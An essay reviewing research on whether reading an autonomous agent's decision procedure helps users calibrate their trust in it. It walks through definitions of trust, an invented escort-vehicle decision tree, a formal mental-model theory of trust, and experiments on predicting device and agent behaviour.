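# Does seeing how an autonomous agent decides help people trust it appropriately?

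## What do trust, competence, predictability and a normal situation mean?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal its user has delegated to it. Autopilots, driverless cars and delivery robots are agents, and so is a program that books travel for someone. The user does not pick each action and often could not say why the agent took it. The agent chooses actions using its decision procedure, which is the rules, model or algorithm it actually runs, not a description someone produces afterwards. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have long asked how far people should trust such systems, and whether seeing the decision procedure would help. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), two robotics researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, argued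 that it can, because it shows users what the agent can do, how it will respond and which situations it treats as normal.

Trusting automation too much or too little causes problems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a heavily cited review, opens with examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

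### Trust and reliance

"Trust" is unusually hard to define. McKnight and Chervany (2000), in *What is Trust?*, found 9, 24 and 18 definitions of it in three unabridged dictionaries, an average of 17, compared with an average of 4.7 for the related words "cooperation", "confidence" and "predictable". They had earlier split trust into several linked parts and defined each. The central part, as they describe it in *The Meanings of Trust*, is the extent to which a person is willing to depend on someone in a particular situation and feels fairly secure about it, although things could turn out badly. Applied to an agent, trust is a user's willingness to depend on it when something can go wrong.

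This definition requires risk, so nobody needs to trust an agent whose failure would do no harm. It also ties trust to a task, so a patient may trust her doctor to treat an illness but not to fly a plane. Finally, it rules out control. A supervisor who watches an employee through a video camera depends on the camera and, on McKnight and Chervany's account, does not trust the employee. This condition is hard to apply to machines, since most users keep some power to interrupt them. Israelsen and Ahmed sensibly relax it, describing a user who is willing to depend on the agent even though she cannot control its every action.

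Reliance is what the user then does, such as accepting the agent's plan, overriding it or switching the agent off. Reliance often doesn't match trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or judge that it isn't worth the effort of setting up. People can also rely on something they don't trust. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), imagines customers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop. They may have no choice but to keep buying there, even though they no longer trust the shop.

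Researchers disagree about where trust belongs in the chain that leads to reliance. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape that attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Others, including McKnight and Chervany, equate trust with the intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, show that the two usages fit together. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour and then stays on her usual road. Her words express an attitude, which they call perceived trustworthiness. Before she acts, she weighs that attitude against the risk she sees in managing without the system, and only then does she form a willingness to depend on it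 or not. She may therefore be sincere about trusting the system and still stay on her usual road because she has more confidence in her own knowledge of the roads.

### Beliefs about the agent, beliefs about the setting

McKnight and Chervany identify four kinds of belief about a person that make others willing to depend on them. Competence is the ability to do what the other person needs done. Predictability is acting consistently enough that others can forecast what one will do in a given situation. Benevolence is caring about the other person's welfare and acting in their interest. Honesty, which their later paper calls integrity, is telling the truth and keeping promises. Which of these matters depends on the case. A patient mostly needs her doctor to be competent, and may not care whether kindness or money motivates the treatment unless the doctor earns more from one treatment than from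 another.

Competence and predictability are different, though easily confused. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is inaccurate but predictable, and anyone who knows about the error can still use it. Lee and See report experiments in which a small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and others in which people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew of the fault in advance. An agent can also be competent but hard to predict, as a strong chess program is for a weak player.

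The four beliefs come from writing about trust between people, and their relative importance changes when the trusted party is a machine. In the definitions that McKnight and Chervany collected in 2000, benevolence made up 39% of the traits mentioned, integrity 27%, competence 20% and predictability 6%. They also noted that a trusted thing may have only some of these traits. For example, a person can believe that the economy is predictable, but it is hard to imagine it having integrity. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore focus on competence and predictability, the two traits mentioned least of the four, together with a belief about the setting.

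Baier would object that this is no longer trust, because she thinks trusting someone means relying on that person's good will, not just on their dependable habits. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular routine as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. The objection is fair as a point about the word "trust", but it changes little for a user who still has to decide whether to depend on a machine under risk. It does show, though, that a competent and predictable machine may not serve its user's interests. A travel program could reliably steer users towards hotels that pay a commission, much like the doctor with a financial interest.

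McKnight and Chervany distinguish beliefs about the trusted party from trust in the setting, which they call system trust. One form of system trust is structural assurance, the belief that regulations, guarantees, contracts or procedures make success likely. This belief can mislead people. NASA had flown twenty-four successful space shuttle launches under its existing launch criteria before Challenger was lost in 1986. When colleagues proposed a cold-weather criterion the day before the disaster, a manager objected that the existing criteria had always worked.

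The other form is situational normality, the belief that the situation is in proper order and the usual expectations hold. The idea goes back to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who in *A Conception of and Experiments With "Trust"* (1963) treated trust as agreement with the basic order of events that makes joint action possible. He studied it by looking at games and by deliberately disrupting ordinary life. In one disruption, retold by McKnight and Chervany, a man mentions that he had a flat tyre on the way to work, and the experimenter asks him what he means. The man turns hostile ("What a crazy question!"). Nobody has lied or shown incompetence, but the trust between them breaks down because a rule of ordinary talk has failed and the man no longer knows what to expect.

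Baier gives an example of trust in a normal situation. A reader who meets a stranger in lonely library stacks assumes that the stranger is there to find books and not to attack anyone. She assumes this because of the place and the roles people normally have in it, not because of evidence about the stranger, and she would probably not notice that she was trusting anyone. Baier compares trust to air, which people notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted.

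Normality is harder to judge with an agent because there are two standards for it. A user judges the situation by what is usual for her, but whether the agent will cope depends on the conditions its designers built or trained it for. For example, low winter sun on a familiar road is ordinary to a driver but may be far outside what a camera-based driving system can handle. The experimenter's question alerted the man with the flat tyre, but an agent may carry on without doing anything odd enough to alert its user.

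### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which trust in machines can rest. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable it is and how well it achieves the operator's goals. Process is how it works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve those goals. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

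Knowledge of the algorithm belongs under process. Lee and See argue that operators will tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms also seem capable of doing the job in the current situation. Someone who understands an algorithm and finds it inadequate has good reason to trust the machine less, so better understanding does not always raise trust. A rise in trust also does not prove that people understand the algorithm.

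Lee and See's vocabulary overlaps with McKnight and Chervany's but doesn't match it exactly. A robot that carries medicines through a hospital can serve as an example.

| Belief | What it would mean for the robot | Nearest basis in Lee and See |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | It can bring the right medicine to the right ward | Performance |
| Predictability | A nurse can forecast what it will do when the lift is full | Performance, in places process |
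| Honesty | Its display shows what it is really doing | Process |
| Benevolence | Its designers built it to serve the ward | Purpose |
| Situational normality | The corridor is in a state its rules can deal with | Parts of process and purpose |
| Structural assurance | The hospital inspects it and the supplier answers for damage | None; part of the organisational context |

People also infer one basis of trust from another. They watch a machine perform and guess how it works, or they learn how it works and estimate how it will perform. The case for letting users inspect a decision procedure depends on the second inference, which users may get wrong. Trust declines when these inferences conflict with what people observe. Trust is also steadier when it rests on several bases rather than one.

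The bases of trust do not develop in a fixed order. In one field study, workers adapting to new technology began with trial and error, then came to understand how it operated, and finally developed something like faith in it. In a laboratory study, by contrast, participants who had read what the automation was for started out with high trust in its purpose, before they had seen much of its performance. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available.

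Two of their points are reasons not to expect too much from inspection. They hold that trust guides reliance when a machine's complexity makes complete understanding impractical, so a user who needs to trust usually cannot know everything about the procedure. They also argue that people feel trust as well as think about it, and that feelings affect analysis more than analysis affects feelings. One boiler operator, moved to a computerised control room, missed the sounds, smells and colour of the fire that he had used to judge how the boiler was running. An accurate account of the control algorithm might not have replaced them.

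### Calibrated trust

The aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the agent can do in each case, rather than simply more trust. Over-trust is more trust than the agent's performance warrants. It can lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation when they should not. Under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is less trust than the performance warrants, and can lead to disuse, in which people reject automation that would have helped them.

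Trusting an agent appropriately case by case requires more than knowing its average success rate. Suppose the hospital robot completes 90% of its trips on dry floors and 50% on wet ones, and three-quarters of its trips are on dry floors. Its overall success rate is then 80%. A nurse who expects 80% on every trip is right about the average, but she under-trusts the robot when the floor is dry and over-trusts it when the floor is wet. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity, and a track record given as a single number supports neither. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely it follows a particular function of the machine, or its capability at a particular moment.

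Over-trust is also different from having a trusting nature. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards machines detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See found the result unexpected, and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

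People can judge an agent accurately and still make bad decisions about using it. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver whose outdated navigation system suggests a detour she would do better to ignore. She may judge the system accurately but follow it anyway because she underrates her own ability to read the traffic. They therefore define appropriate trust by the decision, as using the system in the cases where people's actual prospects are better with it than without it. Israelsen and Ahmed also prefer to look at behaviour, and cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust people reported without a matching change in their actions. When reading the experiments, it therefore matters whether the researchers measured what people said or what they did.

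### Mental models and two ways of explaining an agent

A mental model is the user's own picture of how the agent behaves and why. McKnight and Chervany use the term for the sense people develop over time of the areas in which they can depend on others. Such pictures are incomplete even between people who know each other well. Reading an agent's decision procedure can affect a user's trust only through her mental model, so if she misreads the procedure, her trust is based on that misreading. Researchers can check a mental model by simulation, which means asking people to predict what the agent will do before they see it act.

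An interpretable model is a decision procedure that people can read and follow. Suppose the hospital robot runs on a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. If the battery is below 20%, the robot returns to the dock. Otherwise, it stops if something is within a metre and drives on if not. A nurse who knows the battery level and can see the corridor can work out what the robot will do, because she is following the same tree that the robot runs. She can't learn from the tree whether its rules are good ones, such as whether 20% is enough charge to reach the dock from the far end of the building.

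A post hoc explanation is an account that a person or another program produces after a decision, and it may not describe how the decision was actually made. Suppose a neural network steers the robot. Its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights, adjusted by training, that nobody can read as rules. The robot halts in a corridor. A second program takes the camera image, blanks out one patch after another, and records which change would have made the network drive on. The decisive patch contains a trolley, so the nurse reads on the screen that the robot stopped for a trolley. This may be true, but the patch also contains a lamp's reflection on the floor beside the trolley, and the test would have given the same result if the network had reacted to the reflection. In that case, the robot might not stop for other trolleys, although the nurse would expect it to.

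An interpretable model is clearly distinct in principle from a post hoc explanation, because the model is the decision procedure itself and the explanation is a statement about that procedure. Whether people can follow a procedure is a matter of degree. A nurse could read a decision tree with three questions on a card by the lift, but would never read one with ten thousand branches, even though both are formally open to inspection.

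## How could reading an agent's decision procedure lead to justified trust?

Israelsen and Ahmed use "assurance" for anything about an agent that raises or lowers a user's trust, such as a displayed probability of success or a driverless car slowing down when a collision becomes more likely. Their survey sorts the assurances that engineers design into seven classes by how much the agent's own operation depends on them. Interpretable models rank second because the user reads the same rules that run the agent. Engineers have to choose a readable procedure near the start of a project, rather than add it at the end as they could a warning light.

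Users may not have good reason to want to read an agent's decision procedure. People delegate a task largely to avoid thinking about its details, and having to study the agent's algorithms adds back some of that work. Israelsen and Ahmed answer that a user who delegates is still a supervisor, who needs to know whether the agent can do the job as she intends more than she needs to know exactly how it does it. This answer is in slight tension with their case for interpretable models, which is about showing her exactly how the agent does the job. The two positions are compatible only if how an agent works is good evidence of whether it can do the job.

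### The argument in four steps

The survey states the argument in little more than a paragraph. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. The user can open the agent's actual decision procedure and examine it. This assumes that she sees the whole procedure and has time to look at it. Israelsen and Ahmed leave her to decide when to "peek under the hood", so she must also recognise when a look is worthwhile.
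2. By reading the procedure, she forms a mental model of how the agent behaves. This assumes that she can follow what she reads and keep it in mind while she works. If the procedure were perfectly interpretable, the survey argues, she could understand exactly how the agent would perform its task, down to the level of the program.
3. From the mental model she forms beliefs about the agent's competence, its predictability and the normality of the situation. This assumes that the procedure contains the relevant facts, or that she can supply the missing ones herself.
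4. She relies on the agent where these beliefs support it and steps in where they don't. This assumes that her beliefs guide her actions and that she has something better to do than accept the agent's choice.

Israelsen and Ahmed warn that a user who misinterprets the procedure, or understands only part of it, may rely on the agent wrongly. They consider this a significant risk in complex or specialised work, where users may lack the training to understand what they see. The mistake occurs at step 2, and the later steps would not catch it, because a user can reason correctly from a wrong mental model and act confidently on the result.

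The assumption in step 4 is also weaker than it looks, because people don't always act in line with the trust they report. A user might complete the first three steps correctly and still let the agent continue because she is busy.

A similar argument appears in research on decision support systems, which advise a person who then decides. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) reduces it to the premises that developing trust in such a system requires a mental model and that good mental models consist of explanations of how the system generates its outputs. The paper objects that people routinely trust automation whose inner workings they can't see. That is true, but it doesn't refute Israelsen and Ahmed's argument. They claim only that reading the procedure can produce appropriate trust, and people who trust an opaque machine may be trusting it too much.

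The paper's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Neither the theory it criticises nor the survey specifies how much detail a mental model needs. A "perfectly interpretable" procedure is an extreme case, and most users will get something less. The paper also points out that people find a system more trustworthy when it displays its confidence, describes a typical case or explains what would have changed its output, although none of this reveals the mechanism. So if users trust an agent more after seeing how it works, seeing the mechanism may not be the reason.

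### The escort vehicle

Israelsen and Ahmed illustrate each class of assurance with the same imagined mission. A driverless ground vehicle leads a small convoy, with an important passenger, through a network of roads. A hostile pursuer is somewhere in the network, and the vehicle must reach the exit quickly without meeting it. Roadside sensors report only occasionally, cover only parts of the network and sometimes raise false alarms. The vehicle can go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay where it is. Some routes would let it locate the pursuer before heading for the exit but take a long time, while faster ones leave the pursuer's position uncertain.

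A human supervisor monitors the mission. She doesn't know in detail how the vehicle works, but she can question its actions, make it more aggressive or more conservative, and tell it what she has learned about the pursuer from other sources. She shows whether she trusts the vehicle when she approves or rejects a plan.

In the version about interpretable models, the vehicle chooses its movements with a decision tree that the supervisor can view. When it makes a turn she didn't expect, she finds the conditions in the tree that led to the turn and learns that the vehicle was not well equipped to do what she would have preferred. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that she now understands the decision better and will trust the vehicle more appropriately in future.

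In the story, the supervisor can read the tree to find out why the vehicle made a turn she hadn't predicted. Without the tree, she would have to guess. She might decide that the vehicle had malfunctioned and trust it too little afterwards, or assume that it had detected something she had missed and trust it too much.

But the story is favorable, because she has time to consult the tree during a pursuit and reads it correctly. She also looks up only one decision. Elsewhere in the survey, Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish between asking how a model treats one case and asking whether a pattern holds across cases. Her future trust depends on the pattern, and she may learn little about it from one path through a tree.

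It is also unclear how she learns that the vehicle was badly equipped for her preferred action. A decision tree links conditions to actions, so it could reveal a limit on the vehicle's abilities only if it tested for that limit or left out the action she wanted. Even a missing action shows only that the vehicle won't take it, and she would need to know about the vehicle's wheels, motors and sensors to tell whether it could.

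The tree is also a convenient choice. The survey first describes the mission's planner as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the agent can't directly see everything that matters. Such a planner assigns probabilities to the pursuer's possible locations and searches for the actions that will, on average, score best on escaping quickly and avoiding capture. Engineers usually compute the answer with sophisticated approximations, and a supervisor couldn't look up a turn in them as she can in a tree. Israelsen and Ahmed note that readable models don't always perform worse than unreadable ones, but are hard to transfer from one problem to another and take a lot of work to build, which someone would have to do before the supervisor had a tree to consult.

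### What a reader can learn from three rules

The survey doesn't print the vehicle's tree, so the one below is invented. It is much smaller than a real vehicle would need. "Minutes left" means the time before the convoy must be out of the network.

1. If the estimated chance that a pursuer is ahead exceeds 0.3, turn.
2. Otherwise, if under 10 minutes remain, go straight.
3. Otherwise, wait.

Four situations are enough to show how the rules interact.

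| Estimated chance of a pursuer ahead | Minutes left | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | Turn |
| 0.4 | 5 | Turn |
| 0.2 | 5 | Go straight |
| 0.2 | 25 | Wait |

In the last row, the vehicle waits even though the road is fairly clear and it has plenty of time. This may surprise a supervisor, since most people would expect it to drive on. She can also see that a deadline never overrides a threat. With one minute left, the vehicle still turns at an estimate of 0.31 and goes straight at 0.30. She can work this out before the vehicle has made a single trip, whereas someone who only watched it would have to wait for each combination of threat estimate and time left to come up. This is the best reason to expect that reading the procedure will improve her beliefs about the vehicle's predictability.

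But to forecast the vehicle's action at a real junction, she needs both numbers. She can read the time from a clock. The chance that a pursuer is ahead comes from another program, which combines the sensor reports. Suppose a false alarm raises that program's estimate to 0.4, while the supervisor sees an empty road on her screen and would estimate 0.2. With five minutes left, she applies the tree correctly to her own estimate and expects the vehicle to go straight, but it turns. Israelsen and Ahmed count the program that combines the sensor data as part of the agent, so a supervisor who has read all three rules has still read only part of the decision procedure. If the vehicle displayed its current estimate, she could forecast the turn, but she still wouldn't know whether the estimate was accurate.

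The supervisor can also use the tree to judge the vehicle's competence. The survey's vehicle can reverse, but this tree has no branch for it. If a pursuer blocks a narrow street, she may want the convoy to back out, but she knows from the tree that the vehicle will never do so by itself, however well it can reverse. On a street without side roads, the first rule would still call for a turn. In a version of the survey's story with this tree, she expects the convoy to reverse and it turns instead. She can then find the estimate that triggered the turn and see that the tree has no branch for the choice she would have made.

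She has found some situations in which the vehicle will fail her, but she learns much less about how well it will do in the others. The tree doesn't show whether 0.3 is a sensible threshold, how often the estimate is wrong, which way the vehicle turns or whether the convoy usually escapes. Israelsen and Ahmed write later in the survey that models and logic "are not trustworthy by themselves", because they may contain flaws from the start or stop being valid when their assumptions fail.

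As for normality, the tree reacts to only two quantities. A flooded road or a dead sensor affects its decision only if it changes one of them. The first rule also covers only a pursuer ahead. If one is closing in from behind while the road ahead is clear and 25 minutes remain, the vehicle waits. A supervisor could deduce this from the three rules, but only if she thought to consider the road behind, which none of them mentions.

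### Whose idea of normal?

The meaning of "normality" has changed since McKnight and Chervany used "situational normality" for a person's belief about the setting rather than about the trusted party. The supervisor could form such a belief from a map and a weather report without knowing anything about the vehicle's rules.

When Israelsen and Ahmed argue for interpretable models, they instead treat normality as a fact about the agent. They write that the reader gains a mental model of "what the AIA [artificially intelligent agent] would consider to be situational normality". When they discuss visual displays, normality describes the task at hand, and in one version of the escort story it describes the vehicle. Their general definition of institution-based trust, the category in which McKnight and Chervany placed normality, mentions only regulations. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...]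 that it's going to be all right*, an earlier version of the survey, adopted the whole scheme as "one possible model" that would evolve, so some drift in usage is unsurprising.

The drift matters because the argument also needs the original belief, that this mission is likely to succeed because conditions are normal. The supervisor can't reach that belief from the tree alone, because its three rules are the same on a dry day and during a flood and don't show whether today's roads are in order.

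I think the argument works with one more step. The supervisor reads the procedure to learn which conditions it can handle, then checks the current conditions using another source. If the procedure can handle them, she has good grounds to believe that the situation is normal in the sense that matters for this agent. But she needs information about the road to do this, and in the escort mission the sensors cover only parts of the network. She can't learn about the rest by reading the tree more closely.

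An agent can also treat a situation as normal either because the situation passed an explicit check or because the agent has no check. An explicit check might be a rule that stops the vehicle and alerts the supervisor when sensor readings look unlike anything its designers planned for. A reader can find such a rule and see what triggers it. The survey describes methods of this kind and warns that non-experts may not immediately understand the alerts. The invented tree has no such check, so the vehicle treats a flood as normal because none of its rules distinguishes a flooded road from a dry one. The supervisor has to infer this from the absence of a rule, which is harder than reading a rule that is there.

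Normality also includes roles. McKnight and Chervany write that people have a basis for trust when they believe that their own role and the roles of others suit the situation. A supervisor may assume that the vehicle will call her when it gets into difficulty, but the three rules don't include calling her. If she notices this, she learns that she has to watch the mission more closely, and her trust improves by becoming more cautious.

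### A formal version

Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust*, turn the link between mental models and trust into mathematics. Their user doesn't have a single picture of the agent. She has a set of candidate models, any of which might be the one the agent really uses, and she gives each a probability. She also has her own idea of how someone should ideally do the task, and from it she derives a "contract", a standard that the agent's performance has to meet. Her trust rises with the probability she gives to the agent meeting the contract:

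P(contract met) = sum over all candidate models M of P(contract met, given M) × P(M)

On this theory, trust is appropriate when the probability she assigns to the agent meeting the contract equals the real probability. Watching the agent or receiving an explanation can change her trust by shifting her belief from one candidate to another.

Their example is an office robot that has to make coffee when the coffee powder is on the top shelf. The supervisor considers four equally likely possibilities: the robot can reach the shelf, it can't reach it at all, it has a device for fetching things from high places, or it can't reach the shelf but can collect another packet from a different room. To add some invented numbers, suppose she puts the chance of getting coffee as quickly as she wants at 0.9 if the robot can reach the shelf, 0 if it can't reach it at all, 0.3 if it has the device, and 0.1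 if it has to go to the other room. Her overall probability is the average, 0.325.

In this framework, reading the decision procedure would make her certain of the true model, but she could still misjudge how likely an agent with that model is to meet the contract. For example, a supervisor might know for certain that the robot uses a device but badly overestimate how fast the device works. The formula therefore shows that success at step 2 of Israelsen and Ahmed's argument doesn't guarantee success at step 3.

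The theory's definition of appropriate trust is also easier to satisfy than it should be. Suppose that the robot has the device and that its true chance of success is 0.3. The supervisor's 0.325 is almost exactly right, although she gives three-quarters of her probability to false descriptions of the robot. Now suppose that the contract changes, so that the robot may take as long as it likes but mustn't leave the room. Under this contract, it would always succeed if it could reach the shelf or had the device, and would always fail otherwise. Her probability of success is now 0.5, while the true figure is 1. Her trust was accurate for the first contract only by luck. If she had read and understood the procedure, she could have got both answers right for the same reason. This seems the best argument that reading the procedure leads to justified trust, and not merely to trust that happens to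 be accurate.

Zahedi and colleagues model reliance as a comparison of expected values. If a successful cup of coffee is worth 10 to the supervisor, a failure is worth −20, and refusing the robot's help is worth −5 because she has to make the coffee herself, she should accept only if the robot's chance of success is above 0.5. She would therefore refuse whether she estimates that chance at 0.325 or knows the true figure of 0.3. With the same values for success and failure, learning the truth would change her decision only if refusing were worth between −11 and −10.25. Appropriate reliance therefore requires less accurate beliefs than calibrated trust does, and studying the procedure for an hour may not change her decision unless the options are close in value or her initial beliefs are far from the truth.

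The researchers tested part of the theory on 42 people recruited online. Each participant read about a robot, its task and its limits. One robot had to enter a room but couldn't open a door with a heavy object behind it. Another had to clear a table into a box but couldn't lift large or irregular objects or put anything into a closed box. Participants saw pictures of two or four possible settings, only one of which would let the robot succeed, and rated their trust. They then received information that ruled out some of the settings, and rated their trust again. For half of the participants, this information ruled out the favourable setting.

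Total trust rose for 20 of the 21 people who received good news and fell for 17 of the 21 who received bad news, although the average fall was too small to be statistically significant. Ratings of competence moved as the theory predicted in both groups, but ratings of predictability did not differ significantly between them. Zahedi and colleagues sensibly explain that people with bad news could be quite sure the robot would fail, while many with good news still didn't know whether it would succeed. The trust questionnaire still counted predictability towards trust, although being confident that the robot will fail is a reason to trust it less.

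The participants knew the robot's limits from the start and later learned about the setting. The theory allows for this because a candidate model can include the state of the world as well as the agent's abilities. Israelsen and Ahmed's argument depends on users comparing what an agent can handle with the conditions it faces, and the experiment comes close to testing that step. Participants made the comparison well enough that their competence ratings reflected it. But the researchers had stated the limits in plain words and drawn the possible settings, so nobody had to work out the limits from a decision procedure. The study also took about six and a half minutes on average, and its results concern ratings of a robot, not decisions to rely on one.

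A later version of the paper separates information about performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust in Lee and See's review. Participants played buyers advising their company on whether to purchase a robot, and they rated it before and after watching a video of it at work. In one condition, the video made it less likely that the robot met the contract by a particular process, which should have lowered trust, but total trust rose. Zahedi and colleagues attribute the rise to the video also showing that the robot could do the job. Users who see both how an agent works and that it succeeds may give more weight to the success, even when what they learn about its process should make them more careful.

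## Does seeing the procedure help people predict the agent?

If Israelsen and Ahmed are right, a supervisor who has read an agent's decision procedure should predict its behaviour better than one who hasn't. Researchers can test this by simulation, without asking anyone about trust.

### How researchers measure prediction

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, distinguish three tasks. In simulation, people see the procedure and the facts of a case, and work out the result. In verification, they also see a proposed result and check whether it follows from the procedure. In a counterfactual, or "what if", question, people learn that one fact has changed and decide whether this makes a difference.

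In the invented decision tree for the escort vehicle, the vehicle turns if the estimated chance of a pursuer ahead exceeds 0.3, and otherwise goes straight or waits, depending on the time left. A simulation question might be what the vehicle does when the estimate is 0.4 and 25 minutes are left. It turns. A "what if" question might then be whether it would still turn if the estimate fell to 0.2. The supervisor has to apply the rules twice and compare the results, and she should find that the vehicle would now wait. She faces a question like this whenever she wonders whether telling the vehicle about a false alarm would change its plan.

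A prediction score measures different things depending on whether people can see the procedure while they answer. If it stays on the screen, a correct answer shows that someone can follow written rules, but not that she remembers them. If the researchers remove it first, she has to rely on her mental model of the agent. People can also answer correctly from prior knowledge. Most people expect a car to slow down behind a lorry whatever they have read about its software, so researchers need either an unfamiliar task or a comparison group that hasn't seen the procedure.

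### Knowing how a device works

An early experiment had such a comparison group, although it used a simple device, not an agent. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) gave 40 people a control panel with switches, buttons and lights. The goal was to make one light flash. Everyone learned ten sequences of steps, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

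Half of the participants learned only the steps. The others first studied a description and a diagram of the device's internal workings. The device supposedly fired the Starship Enterprise's phasers by sending power from an energy booster through one of two accumulators to the phaser bank. This second group had to pass a quiz on the material before learning the same steps. The researchers then removed the diagram and tested everyone immediately and again a week later.

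Participants who had learned how the device worked performed 80% of the test trials correctly, compared with 67% for the others. They were also better at finding shortcuts. Some of the taught sequences included pointless steps, which people could skip if they understood what the indicator lights meant. After a week, the informed group skipped them in 48% of the trials where this was possible, and the other group in 16%.

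The informed group also learned the sequences faster, saving about 760 seconds in total, but they had spent an average of 1,141 seconds studying the description. Someone who needed only those ten sequences would have spent less time overall by learning them by rote.

In a second experiment, ten people had to discover for themselves how to make the light flash. This is closer to a test of prediction, since someone who can foresee what a switch will do doesn't need to try it. The five who knew how the device worked took an average of 7.4 actions to find their first working sequence, which required at least 7. Four of the other five first found a sequence that required only 5 actions, but they took 26 to find it.

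The device then began to malfunction. On their first run through the malfunctions, the uninformed group tried 23.1 actions per malfunction and the informed group 9.2. By the third run, the uninformed group needed 8.2, although three of its five members had not reached steady performance when their time ran out. Experience can therefore largely replace knowledge of the mechanism, but only after many failed attempts, which would be a problem with a real vehicle.

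Kieras and Bovair argue that knowing how a device works helps people only if they can infer from it what to do. That knowledge can be quite shallow, since their participants never learned how an accumulator works and the phasers were fictional. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that information about the system's overall function and general principles was unimportant. If the same holds for agents, a user who wants to predict one needs to know the conditions that lead to each action more than the theory behind its planner.

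Knowing the mechanism also led to mistakes. Participants sometimes gave up without pressing the firing button because they had wrongly concluded that the device couldn't work. This accounted for 28% of the informed group's errors and 5% of the other group's. The informed group made far fewer errors overall, 174 against 300, but made this one about three times as often. Informed participants also failed to draw conclusions they could have drawn. In one malfunction, about 80% of them tried switching to the other accumulator, even though a lit indicator showed that the phaser bank itself was broken and switching was pointless.

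### The same rules in different formats

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared three ways to present a readable model for credit scoring. According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, the participants classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables in which each case matches exactly one row. But they were all business students new to all three formats, and the models had only two possible outputs. Lage and colleagues cite an older study of games that found users preferred trees to tables, so the best format may depend on the task.

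*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) tested explanation formats on an autonomous agent, a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car chose its actions with a decision tree that had seven yes-or-no questions and eight endpoints. The tree was three levels deep, so each action depended on the answers to three questions. The researchers took the tree from a collection of 200 driving procedures that people had specified.

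They recruited 231 people online and gave each of them the procedure in one of four formats:

- a diagram of the tree
- a paragraph that a program had generated from the tree with a template
- a tidier text with simpler language and indentation
- a short computer program made of if-else statements.

All four formats contained the same complete and accurate rules, so any systematic difference in how well people predicted the car would come from how the rules were presented.

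Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended either in a crash or at the finish line. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose the car's next actions from five options and rated their confidence. Finally, they answered the same four questions again with the procedure in front of them. Tambwekar and Gombolay calculated a score for the change:

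score = sum over the four questions of (confidence after × result after) − (confidence before × result before)

The result is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence ranges from 0.2 to 1. Someone who first answers wrongly with a confidence of 0.6 and then correctly with 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points on that question. Someone who was right both times, with the same rise in confidence, gains 0.2. People score higher when they are confident in correct answers, which is relevant to calibrated trust. But the score can also rise when people predict no better than before, so the number of correct answers is easier to interpret.

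On the four-question test, people who had the tree answered about 1.3 more questions correctly than those who had the tidier text, and about 1.1 more than those who had the template text. These are large differences for such a short test. On the score, which can range from −8 to 8, people who had the tree were 2.5 points above those who had the tidier text, and people who had the program were 1.4 points above that same group.

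The participants' opinions didn't match their performance. They rated the tidier text as more useful than the tree or the program, although people predicted what the car would do less well with it. The program did worse than the other three formats for ease of use, and one participant called it "functionally useless" for the task. A participant who had the tree said it drew attention to the other car that mattered most in the decision.

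Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the formats, but a correct prediction could also give people a reason to trust the car less. One of the answer options was that the car would keep its speed and crash into the car ahead.

The more computer science experience people had, the worse the text formats did relative to the tree and the program, both in people's predictions and in several of their ratings. The results for people with little experience are less clear. An earlier report of the experiment, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), states that this group predicted the car's behavior better with the tidier text than with the tree. That is hard to reconcile with the main result, since only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience.

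The estimate may instead describe how much the tree's advantage shrank for inexperienced people. If it has the same baseline as the main result, their advantage from the tree was 0.36 points rather than 2.52. Either way, the main result overstates how much a tree helps people without a technical background. Experience was also self-reported, and Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest replacing the rating with a short test.

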